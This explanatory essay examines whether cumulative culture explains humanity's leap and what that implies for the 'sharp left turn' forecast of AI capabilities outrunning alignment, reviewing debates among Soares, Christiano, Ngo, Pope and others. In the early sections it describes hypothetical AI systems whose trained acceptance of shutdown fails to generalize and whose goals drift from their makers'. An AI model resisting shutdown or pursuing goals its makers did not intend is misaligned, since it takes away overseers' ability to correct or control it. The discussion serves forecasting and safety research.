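# Gene-culture coevolution and the sharp left turn: did culture cause humanity's leap, and does that tell us anything about AI?

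## The sharp left turn and the human example

In gene-culture coevolution, cultural practices alter which genes natural selection favours, and those genes in turn alter what culture people can learn. Anthropologists and biologists use it to explain how humans came to differ so much from other apes. It also features in arguments about artificial intelligence, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence emerging. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, and humans have since travelled to the Moon. If a small change in brains was enough for that, a small change in an AI system might produce a similar leap. This inference is less obvious if the cause was cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

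The "sharp left turn" is the best-known forecast that draws on the human example. Nate Soares coined the term for a predicted event in which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training, but its alignment (the degree to which it pursues what its makers intend) does not carry over.

### Soares's argument

In a 2022 post, Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills generalize well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The team probably won't have trained it for its most impressive feats. Similarly, human brains evolved for other work but were good enough at rocketry to get people to the Moon. Soares adds that the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by life on Earth rose sharply after humans arrived.

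Soares explains the leap with the idea of an "attractor well", a hollow that things slide into from many starting points. In his account, very different training tasks push a system toward the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple underlying logical structure, much as the same arithmetic underlies every sum about bags of apples. A system trained far enough will therefore slide into general competence. Soares thinks natural selection could also produce general intelligence this way, without foresight.

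The well leaves open which goal the competence serves, and Soares calls this goal a free parameter. Good reasoning about chemistry is the same whether someone wants to cure a disease or spread one. He sees no comparable well that would draw a system's goals toward those of its makers.

His evidence for this half of the argument is contraception. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment both habits served fitness well enough. Much later, humans became able to understand genetics and could in principle have started to eat and mate by explicitly calculating fitness. Instead, they invented condoms, and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

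Writers on AI describe this arrangement as one optimizer inside another. The outer optimizer here is evolution, a slow search process that shifts the mix of genes over many generations. The inner optimizer is the brain, a faster learner that the search produced and that learns within a single lifetime. Evolution selected for fitness, but the creatures it produced wanted food, sex and company, which correlated with fitness only in the old environment. In Soares's analogy, AI training corresponds to evolution and the trained system to the brain.

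He illustrates how this might happen with an invented company called OpenMind. Its engineers use video games and simulations to train systems to let designated characters remove them from play, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, and the engineers conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities start to generalize. Its training against wishful thinking carries over because accurate belief is part of general competence, but its training to accept shutdown does not, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

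Soares therefore gives little weight to good behaviour before the turn. He says that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to be more willing than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of genetic fitness. This makes his forecast hard to test in advance, which he admits is inconvenient. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

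He sees recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into ever more capable versions, as only one way the turn could happen. Humans are far more capable than every other animal even though they cannot rewrite their own minds. He also grants that engineers have better odds than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust how they train an AI.

Soares says he often hears the reply that humans beat the rest of the ecosystem simply through "the invention of culture", and that nothing growing up inside our existing culture could do the same to us. He declines to argue the point in that post. Quintin Pope took it up a year later in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributing the human leap to people passing on what they learned to later generations. The objection concerns the leap in ability, not the contraception example. It still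 matters for the forecast as a whole, because if abilities grew slowly, engineers would have time to notice and correct drifting goals.

### Chimps, humans and the speed of takeoff

People already disagreed about the meaning of the human leap before Soares wrote. They were debating whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be fast or slow. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that it would probably be slow. "Slow" is relative here. Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano expected the world economy, which then doubled about every 25 years, to double within some four-year span before it first doubled within a single year. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

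The human case is awkward for this view. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee, yet only humans have mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also compares the timescales. If the 500 million years of evolution since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since the mid-1950s, humans and chimpanzees split seven million years ago, or about one year ago in AI time, which leaves little time for gradual progress. He rightly calls the comparison very forced, because the result depends on the starting point. If the clock starts at the origin of life, some 3.8 billion years ago, the year shrinks to about six weeks.

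Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the abilities in question. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), called it the changing selection pressures argument. A chimpanzee's success has little to do with making tools, doing science or accumulating culture. Natural selection acts on reproduction now, so it does not favour a skill because it will be useful a hundred generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at culture could therefore go unselected for a very long time. When circumstances changed and such skills began to raise individual fitness, they improved quickly.

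AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout, so they have a strong incentive to find any simple change that would make a system much more useful and to make it early. Christiano argues that progress is generally smooth on the measure someone is optimizing and can jump on any other. Evolution was not optimizing for general intelligence, which is the main measure that AI companies optimize.

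Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a firm that keeps designing better products but has never set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions. The products were a resource overhang, a large unused reserve that a small change can suddenly put to use. A firm that cared about profit would not have let the reserve build up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, replied in his 2021 exchange with Christiano on takeoff speeds. He argued that chimpanzees are useless for building nuclear plants because they are not general, and that selecting for usefulness would not have produced a chimpanzee 95% as general as a human with a tenth of the impact. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals gave humans brains that could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. Natural selection could not have added many genes in so short a time,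 so he concluded that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to open up many domains at once. He considers this a fact about the space of possible minds, and thinks AI researchers could run into it too.

He concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. This concession matters because Christiano's argument requires that some small changes have large effects. The two men disagree about whether developers would leave such a change unused for long. The comparison with chimpanzees cannot settle that. The step from chimpanzee to human felt to Alexander like a discontinuity, but Christiano persuaded him not to put too much weight on it.

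### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Ngo asked why chimpanzees, which have fairly good memories and social skills, never developed anything like human language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important.

He put a 40% probability on advanced culture not being very useful to an animal whose other abilities are below the human level. Copying errors are one reason to think so. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of transmission lasts on average 1/(1 − *p*) steps, which is 10 steps at 90% accuracy and 20 steps at 95%. A modest gain in memory or attention can therefore double how long a skill survives. Ngo cited simulations by Lewis and Laland in which the value of culture rose steeply with copying accuracy, and he suggested that larger social groups could have a similar effect.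 On this account, the jump comes from the nature of the abilities themselves, so AI might show one too, even if its developers aim steadily at usefulness. One commenter objected that even if each skill has a threshold, culture as a whole may not, because some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Ngo accepted that the simulations were not conclusive, but thought copying accuracy would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

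Ngo gave 45% to the explanation that fits Christiano's argument, which is that culture would have been useful to chimpanzees but natural selection did not directly favour it. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about lies while speakers have to worry about getting nothing in return. If these obstacles held culture back, a process that selected for it directly would have produced it sooner and more gradually, and AI development should be smoother than human evolution was. But many kinds of altruism face the same obstacles and evolved anyway, often starting among kin, so Ngo finds it odd that early culture did not if it was even more valuable. He still kept his estimate high because, in a thought experiment, a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could plausibly give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

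Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities already in place. Infants pick up language easily, which looks like a sophisticated ability of this kind. This explanation again points toward a fast takeoff for AI, because a system that had acquired the prerequisites might then add important new skills in quick succession. In total, he put slightly more than half the weight on explanations that favour a jump. He called the figures very rough, and a reasonable person could move ten points from one explanation to another without contradicting the evidence he cites.

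Christiano's argument also assumes that AI developers will not overlook simple improvements, even if natural selection did. Ngo put the probability that they will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement at only 30%. He recalls that the field dismissed the potential of neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers may also fail to select for an ability they know they want, because an optimization process does most of the detailed design of modern systems, using whatever tasks are easy to measure.

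Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the argument was about what evolution optimizes for, not how well it optimizes, as Ngo had read it. Shah imagines a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very fast, thanks to years of mathematical practice. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but nobody would call the earlier neglect of algebra an oversight, because the aim was physics. By the same reasoning, AI developers as crude as natural selection would still make smooth progress in usefulness if they selected for usefulness. Ngo thought the two descriptions were roughly equivalent, given that culture eventually proved so good for fitness.

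Shah seems to read Christiano more accurately. But Ngo's worry about easily measured tasks still applies, because a developer who selects for test scores in the hope of getting general ability is also selecting for something other than what they want. Ngo moved only slightly toward fast takeoff afterward, reasoning that a rebuttal to a rebuttal, several steps removed from the original question, should not change anyone's view much.

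### Culture as a step from zero to one

Christiano listed culture alongside technology and science. In the comments on his exchange with Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett made culture central to his argument. He took as roughly correct the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that accumulated know-how and genes for learning it reinforced each other. Barnett argued that a lineage can go for a very long time without accumulating any culture, but that its power grows explosively once it can accumulate a little. He called this a zero-to-one discontinuity, and held that becoming able to accumulate culture slightly faster does not bring a second one.

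Barnett drew a reassuring conclusion about AI. The first humans with cumulative culture had no competitors who also had it, but an AI that accumulates knowledge somewhat faster than people do would arrive in a world already full of accumulated knowledge. Barnett expected such an AI to become one more input to the human economy, comparable to a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can easily copy. He expected it to speed up technological progress but not to found its own civilization.

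Barnett's argument depends heavily on the word "slightly". Another commenter in the same thread agreed that the accumulation of knowledge had been the bottleneck for humans, but attributed its limits mostly to biology: people sleep, grow less adaptable with age, die, and cannot run copies of themselves. An AI without those limits might accumulate knowledge much faster, and Barnett's argument does not cover that case. The arithmetic of copying errors also weakens his argument somewhat. Raising accuracy from 95% to 97.5% doubles how long a skill lasts, just as raising it from 90% to 95% did, so large returns may continue after culture has begun.

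Barnett made a related point elsewhere in the discussion, that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue on a particular day, and that such steps are compatible with gradual progress unless the first step is momentous. The first step into cumulative culture clearly was momentous. His argument therefore rules out a repeat of that step, but leaves open whether AI systems entirely lack some other ability that would have as large an effect.

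## How genes and culture shaped human ability together

The theory that Barnett borrowed from Henrich belongs to a research tradition called dual inheritance theory. Its supporters hold that humans inherit both genes and culture, that both evolve, and that each changes the selection acting on the other. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out much of the mathematics in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), adapting models that biologists used to track genes in a population. Henrich popularized the theory in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

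Practices can evolve because people differ in what they do and are choosy about whom they copy. Unlike a gene, a practice need not come from a parent. A young hunter can learn from the best hunter in the camp, but often can't tell which habits make that person successful. The learner therefore copies the arrows, the routes and perhaps the prayers. Some of these habits may be useless, but copying them all lets the useful ones spread even if nobody knows which they are.

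Henrich's best-known example is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented sensibly would drop most of the work. Chronic poisoning takes years to appear, and few people would connect it with their cooking. The full routine could survive without anyone understanding cyanide, as long as households that followed it did better and others copied them. When the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century, they did not take the routine with it, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs in parts of the continent.

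Laboratory work supports the general idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, describes experiments in which people pass a task along a chain. Solutions can improve from one person to the next simply because people copy the successful ones, even though nobody correctly understands why they work.

Know-how affects genetic evolution by changing who thrives. Once a group has a stock of useful practices, children who learn well from others benefit more, so selection favours brains suited to learning. People with such brains can retain and pass on more know-how, which further increases the benefit of learning.

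### Milk, hands and brains

The best-documented genetic response to culture is lactase persistence. Like other mammals, most people stop producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, after early childhood, but in some people it stays active. Roughly a third of people today can drink milk throughout life without discomfort, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. Variants that cause persistence came under strong selection in several populations of Eurasia and Africa, according to Stock and Wells (2023) in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. The European variant is recent. In *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) cite ancient DNA evidence that it was rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe.

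*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), by Richard Evershed and colleagues, proposes that selection for the ability to digest milk was strongest in crises, when diarrhoea from milk could kill someone already starving or ill. The team traced milk use over about 9,000 years from nearly 7,000 fat residues in pottery, found at more than 550 sites, and compared it with ancient DNA. Europeans used milk widely for thousands of years before the variant became common, around 1000 BC. Heavier milk use did not predict stronger selection, as would be expected if the variant spread simply because it let people get more food from their herds. Signs of famine and of dense settlement predicted its rise better. In modern British data, people without the variant drink nearly as much milk as those with it, with little apparent harm.

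The explanation still needs dairying, since the variant is of little use without fresh milk. But a practice can evidently be common for millennia before genes respond to it, and sometimes they barely respond. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy but mostly lack lactase persistence.

Milk drinking is also much too recent to explain human brains. Nobody has Stone Age DNA from the relevant populations, so researchers have to compare fossils with tools. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews this evidence for hominins, the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees. A *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that braces the joint at the base of the middle finger, which would have helped grip large tools. Hand-axes appeared roughly 1.8 million years ago. The new anatomy may have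 made hand-axes possible, or using them regularly may have favoured the anatomy, but there are too few fossils to tell which.

For the brain, Key cites a study that trained present-day volunteers to make stone tools. Training changed the connections between regions at the side and front of the brain, and people whose brains were wired in certain ways made better tools. Natural selection could therefore have favored that wiring, but the study is far from showing that it did. Key calls several of the proposed loops conjecture, including those for throwing and upright walking.

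### Why culture rarely gets started

A feedback loop explains continued growth, but not how the loop began. A large brain uses a lot of energy. If its main use is learning from others, it justifies that energy only when others know something worth learning, and in a population with little culture they don't. Biologists call this a fitness valley, because the first steps toward an eventual advantage leave an animal worse off.

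*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* gives an idea of how accurate copying must be for large brains to evolve readily. In simulated populations that already relied on social learning, large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85%. In populations that mostly learned alone, which is the more plausible starting point, accuracy had to be close to 100%. The modellers deliberately chose assumptions that disfavoured social learning, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than the exact figures.

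Henrich offers an admittedly speculative explanation of how our ancestors crossed the valley. They were large apes that began living on the ground, where their hands were free for tools and predators drove them into bigger groups. Bigger groups have more skills to copy, so social learning became more rewarding before brains had grown much. Pair bonds then helped the young recognize their fathers' relatives as well as their mothers'. This gave the young more people to learn from and gave mothers more help raising slow-growing, large-brained children. Baboons also live on the ground in large groups, so the first part of this explanation can't be sufficient. The part about pair bonds depends on family arrangements that are hard to infer from fossils.

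### How accurate copying keeps a skill alive

Copying errors help to explain why culture is so hard to build up. If each copy succeeds with probability *p*, a skill survives *t* copies in a row with probability *p*^*t*. Adding these probabilities, and counting the inventor as the first step, gives Ngo's formula for how long a skill lasts: 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). Accuracy matters even more over many copies. The chance of surviving 50 copies is about 0.5% at 90% accuracy and 7.7% at 95%, or about fifteen times as high.

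This calculation describes a single line of teachers and pupils, and every such line eventually ends. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) worked out what happens when each learner tries to learn from *n* different people. In a large population, the skill can persist if *p* × *n* is greater than 1. With two teachers, each attempt has to succeed more than half the time. With ten, a success rate of about 23% is enough to keep the skill in 90% of the population. A tradition that infant apes learn only from their mothers will fade unless copying is almost perfect, the skill greatly improves survival, or the young could easily have worked it out for themselves.

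Cumulative culture also requires that skills build on one another. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a group that starts with two simple practices out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents a practice from scratch, combines two, modifies one or loses one. Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variance in a combined measure of cumulative culture, and the rate of combination explained 30%. Inventing more practices from scratch made no significant difference.

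The threshold at one half is partly arithmetic, since a group that loses practices more often than it gains them will eventually have none left. But loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently. A more serious weakness is that the loss rate is only a proxy for copying accuracy, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* also provides some contrary evidence, from an experiment in which tools improved along chains of human participants without specialized, high-fidelity learning. Accurate copying may matter most for complicated techniques that a learner can't reconstruct from the finished object.

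### How many people a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled another possible limit, the number of people who learn from one another. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but the results vary and a lucky few surpass their model. The average change in skill per generation is:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here z̄ is the group's average skill, and Δz̄ is the change in it. α is the typical shortfall in copying, which is large for skills that are hard to learn, and β measures how widely the results vary. The expression ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich chose for the results. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from being able to copy the best of *N*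 attempts.

The two terms cancel when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577), and skill decays below that number. The threshold is about 83 learners if α is five times β, about 616 if it is seven times β, and about 1,674 if it is eight times β. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the required population by about 2.7, so a shrinking group should lose its hardest skills first.

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had become scarcer in Tasmania over thousands of years and vanished about 3,500 years ago. Henrich assumed about 800 learners in an estimated population of 4,000. In the model, that many learners can sustain a skill with a ratio of seven but not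 one with a ratio of eight. He doubted that the cold climate had made better tools unnecessary, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived even further south and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. In their view, bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. The critics also doubt that people in small societies generally copy the best performer. Many learn mainly from their parents, and if everyone does so, the effect of population size disappears. Of the eight studies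 they found that had tested population size alongside a rival factor, such as environmental risk, two found the predicted link with cultural complexity.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), replied that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. They added that several of the negative studies used census counts, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. In laboratory experiments, larger and better-connected groups accumulate more skill.

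The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks. In Henrich's extended formula, people learn from their parents without loss, so average skill stays constant if everyone copies a parent. If people also made ordinary copying errors when learning from parents, a group would need more people than the formula suggests. The point about census counts is fair, but few field studies measure how many people share information, so the theory is hard to test outside the laboratory. Tasmania now looks like a poor example, because the skill that people clearly lost was not especially difficult.

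### When culture began to accumulate

Stone tools can help date the start of cumulative culture. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from across the archaeological record. They estimated that toolmaking without accumulated knowledge takes between one and six steps, based on tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by inexperienced humans, and random flaking.

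Hominin tools stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Making them took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterward. The change may have come before the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, which would make cumulative culture older than our species.

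This date is best read as a latest date for the start of cumulative culture. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi warns in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that ropes, nets and wooden structures may be older and have left no trace. People may also have passed on toolmaking long before they improved it much. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the African record of Oldowan tools, an early and simple type, and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make them.

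The date is hard to reconcile with the feedback loop, because *Homo erectus* already had a larger brain and smaller teeth than its predecessors more than a million years earlier. Either know-how was already accumulating and the evidence has rotted away, or something else drove the early growth of the brain, possibly diet or the benefits of solving problems on one's own.

### Better learners or better thinkers?

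Researchers broadly agree that humans depend on socially learned know-how far more than other animals do, and that culture has altered some human genes. They disagree about whether this dependence comes mainly from special skills for learning from others or from greater general intelligence.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool, the children and chimpanzees got about 70% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution and following a gaze, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. A general advantage in intelligence should have appeared in both kinds of task. The comparison is not entirely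 fair to the apes, though, because the demonstrators were human. It is also limited to toddlers, whose brains and reasoning will keep developing for years.

In Henrich's stories of stranded explorers, intelligent adults evidently couldn't work out what local people knew in the time they had. John Franklin's Arctic expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all of its men died in a region where Netsilik Inuit had long hunted seals and raised children. In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies and lived on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless people prepare it properly, which the local Yandruwandha knew how to do. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. These cases don't separate the effects of social learning from those of intelligence, though, because a chimpanzee living among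 the Netsilik would not have learned to hunt seals.

In 2010, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans came to fill a "cognitive niche", living by reasoning about cause and effect, and that this intelligence evolved together with language and cooperation because each made the others more valuable. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that supporters of such accounts disagree about whether the intelligence consists of many innate modules or one general-purpose ability. The early growth of the brain fits this view fairly well, but cassava processing does not, because people did better by trusting a routine than by reasoning about it. The explanations based on intelligence and on culture also overlap, since a good memory and a grasp of causes make someone better at both learning and inventing. The evidence is not good enough to say how much each contributed.

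Recent experiments have made the distinction between human and animal culture less clear. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a box that released food if they fetched a ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that five of 15 bumblebees learned to solve a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, although no untrained bee had solved it alone.

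In both experiments, animals learned something they apparently could not invent, an ability many researchers had considered distinctively human. But humans supplied the first solution in both, so neither shows animals building up a skill over generations. Homing pigeons come closer, because their routes improve as inexperienced birds fly with experienced ones. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect in simulated agents without sophisticated communication or thought.

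Whether this counts as cumulative culture depends on the definition. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) quotes one definition that requires only innovations that make a group's repertoire more complex, and another that requires results no individual could invent. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that accumulation doesn't distinguish human culture from other animals' traditions, because those can build up too. They say that animal traditions soon reach a limit, whereas human culture has no obvious one. They suggest this is because people can put together and pass on long sequences of instructions, with smaller tasks nested inside larger ones. If they are right, other animals have already taken the zero-to-one step that Barnett described, and we need to explain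 why only humans kept accumulating culture.

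## Pope's argument and whether it gets human history right

Quintin Pope argues that death used to erase what each generation learned, and that only humans kept accumulating culture because they found a way to save some of it. He published the argument in April 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in the AI Worldviews Contest, run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that wanted challenges to its own views. A staff member later cautioned that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views much.

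Pope's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We understand why humans leapt ahead. Culture stopped death from wiping out each generation's learning.
2. AI development has no such mechanism.
3. So nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, either as evidence or as an illustration.

Pope supports his account of history by comparing the life cycles of humans and other animals. In most species, the brains of each generation go through billions of steps of learning, and the learning disappears when the animals die. They pass on only their genes, and natural selection changes the mix slightly. Humans go through the same cycle, but they teach some of what they know to their successors, who start with better material to learn from. Pope likens this to knowledge distillation, in which engineers train one AI model on the output of another.

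In Pope's account, the resource overhang was the learning that died with each animal. Our ancestors' brains improved steadily, but this mattered little while each brain's learning was lost. Once some of that learning could accumulate, progress sped up enormously without any sudden change in the brain. Pope therefore sees no general tendency for a learner's abilities to jump suddenly. He says the human leap required an outer process that gave its inner learners about a billion times more optimization than it did itself and then discarded each of them, and that engineers don't build AI this way.

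Pope compares citing evolution as evidence about AI to taking safety lessons from EVO-Inc., an imaginary car company run by insane space clowns. Its cars explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to think about fuel tanks, but they can't learn how to make them safe from EVO-Inc.'s crash record.

### How much faster is culture than genes?

Pope puts a number on the overhang. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds:

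2 × 631 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per brain per generation

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000 updates that persist

He rounds these to 1.2 billion and 100,000. He divides by 10,000 because he assumes that only 1/10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. Since he counts natural selection as making one update per generation, culture is about 100,000 times faster by his estimate.

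The multiplication is right, but the two kinds of update are hard to compare. In one generation, births and deaths across a population can shift the frequencies of thousands of gene variants. A brain update can also change many connections at once. Neither kind of update has an obvious size, so the ratio of the number of updates isn't the ratio of information gained. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more than a genetic one, which would make his figure too low, but he doesn't measure either.

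Brain updates also differ in value. Many record where someone left a knife or what a neighbour said yesterday. The discount of one in 10,000 allows for this, but Pope chose it for illustration, and the estimate of how much faster culture is than genes depends directly on it. If one update in a million persists, culture is about 1,300 times faster. It is slower than genes only if fewer than one in 1.3 billion persist.

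Duplication is a bigger problem, because people spend much of their learning on things that others already know, such as how to walk, speak and cook. A daughter who masters her mother's way of preparing cassava preserves a skill but adds nothing to what people collectively know. Pope's fraction therefore has to count only learning that is both new and lasting. He counts just one brain per generation, which lowers his estimate, but a million people who learn much the same things don't discover a million times as much as one person does.

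Taken literally, the result means that one generation of culture equals 100,000 generations of genetic change, or two million years. Culture changed far more slowly than that for most of the Stone Age. Toolmaking hardly advanced in the 60,000 or so generations between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago. A factor of 100,000 might fit recent centuries, but it can't have applied from the beginning.

Pope is right that culture works faster than genetic evolution. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich agree that it produces useful tools much more rapidly, but they add that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by organisms without cultural learning.

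### Other animals also pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, judged Pope's history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals hand down more than genes. Many young animals learn from their parents by imitation or teaching, mothers pass on microbes and hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved again and again. Kulveit therefore finds it odd that a huge benefit of exactly this kind should have remained unclaimed. If transmission alone were enough, other species that learn from their parents should have built civilizations too.

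Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a new search process. Practices spread from brain to brain, varying and competing as genes do, but faster. Such a process can start abruptly after a small change, as an epidemic does when the average number of people each case infects rises from just below one to just above it. The process could then have led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade. He lists other possible causes of the human leap, including competition to outwit one another and selection for tameness. He doesn't claim to know which is right, and says nobody else knows either.

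Pope replied that the animal channels are roughly saturated. A young animal may learn to hunt from its mother, but it ends up knowing about as much as she did. Each generation therefore gets the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide. If genes add an amount *g* per generation and the other channels hold a constant stock *C*, the lineage has *C* + *gt* after *t* generations. Human culture adds a further amount *c* each generation, so the total grows faster, reaching *C* + (*g* + *c*)*t*.

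This answers the point about missing civilizations, since a species can teach its young for millions of years without accumulating more knowledge. It doesn't explain why the stock of knowledge stayed constant in other animals. The stock stops growing when each generation loses as much as it adds, and something must have upset that balance in our lineage.

Pope said that he wasn't trying to explain why humans were the exception. He thinks the overhang is necessary but not sufficient for sudden progress, and accepts that other conditions mattered, such as paying enough attention to other members of the species and not living entirely in water. He thinks his argument about AI still holds because a process without the overhang can't produce the leap.

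Kulveit still disagreed, because he thought the channels had room to spare and animals sent little through them since sending more brought no net benefit. He also distinguished more data from better software. An old telephone line can carry far more data with a modem at each end than it does in a voice call, and symbolic language might have been a similar upgrade. He imagined a world where reciting exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by half. A species there could have ample capacity to transmit learning but not gain this advantage until it happened to find the code.

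The two explanations imply different causes of sudden jumps. If culture helped by supplying more data, progress should follow the supply of data, and a jump requires a large store that was previously inaccessible. If the leap instead depended on a particular piece of code, a small discovery could set off a jump without much warning. Pope could also call the unused telephone line an overhang, but Kulveit objected that the word would then cover almost anything, perhaps even the energy stored in wood. With a definition that broad, one can easily claim that every leap needs an overhang, but the claim makes it no easier to tell whether AI development has one.

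This is a difficulty for Pope's fallback. If leaps require a large store of discarded learning and AI has none, it doesn't matter that we can't list the other conditions humans met. But one leap can't show that every leap requires such a store.

### Mirror neurons and signing apes

Kulveit's reply relies on two pieces of evidence about other primates, both weaker than he suggests. One is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. He cites a finding that about 10% of neurons in two parts of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, and infers that monkeys have a wide channel for copying behaviour.

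Macaques, the monkeys in which researchers first found mirror neurons, are not known for imitating well. Gross (2006), in *Evolution of Neonatal Imitation*, reported a general belief that monkeys don't use imitation as a form of social learning, despite having these cells. Later studies found evidence of imitation in other monkeys. Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, let marmosets watch another marmoset open a plastic box in a peculiar way. A statistical test classed 13 of the observers' 14 movements as matching the demonstration. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, which describes copying among vervet monkeys, suggests that researchers may have been too quick to look for other functions for mirror neurons. Still, copying a way to open a box is much simpler than taking in a body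 of knowledge, and counting neurons doesn't show how much a young monkey will remember.

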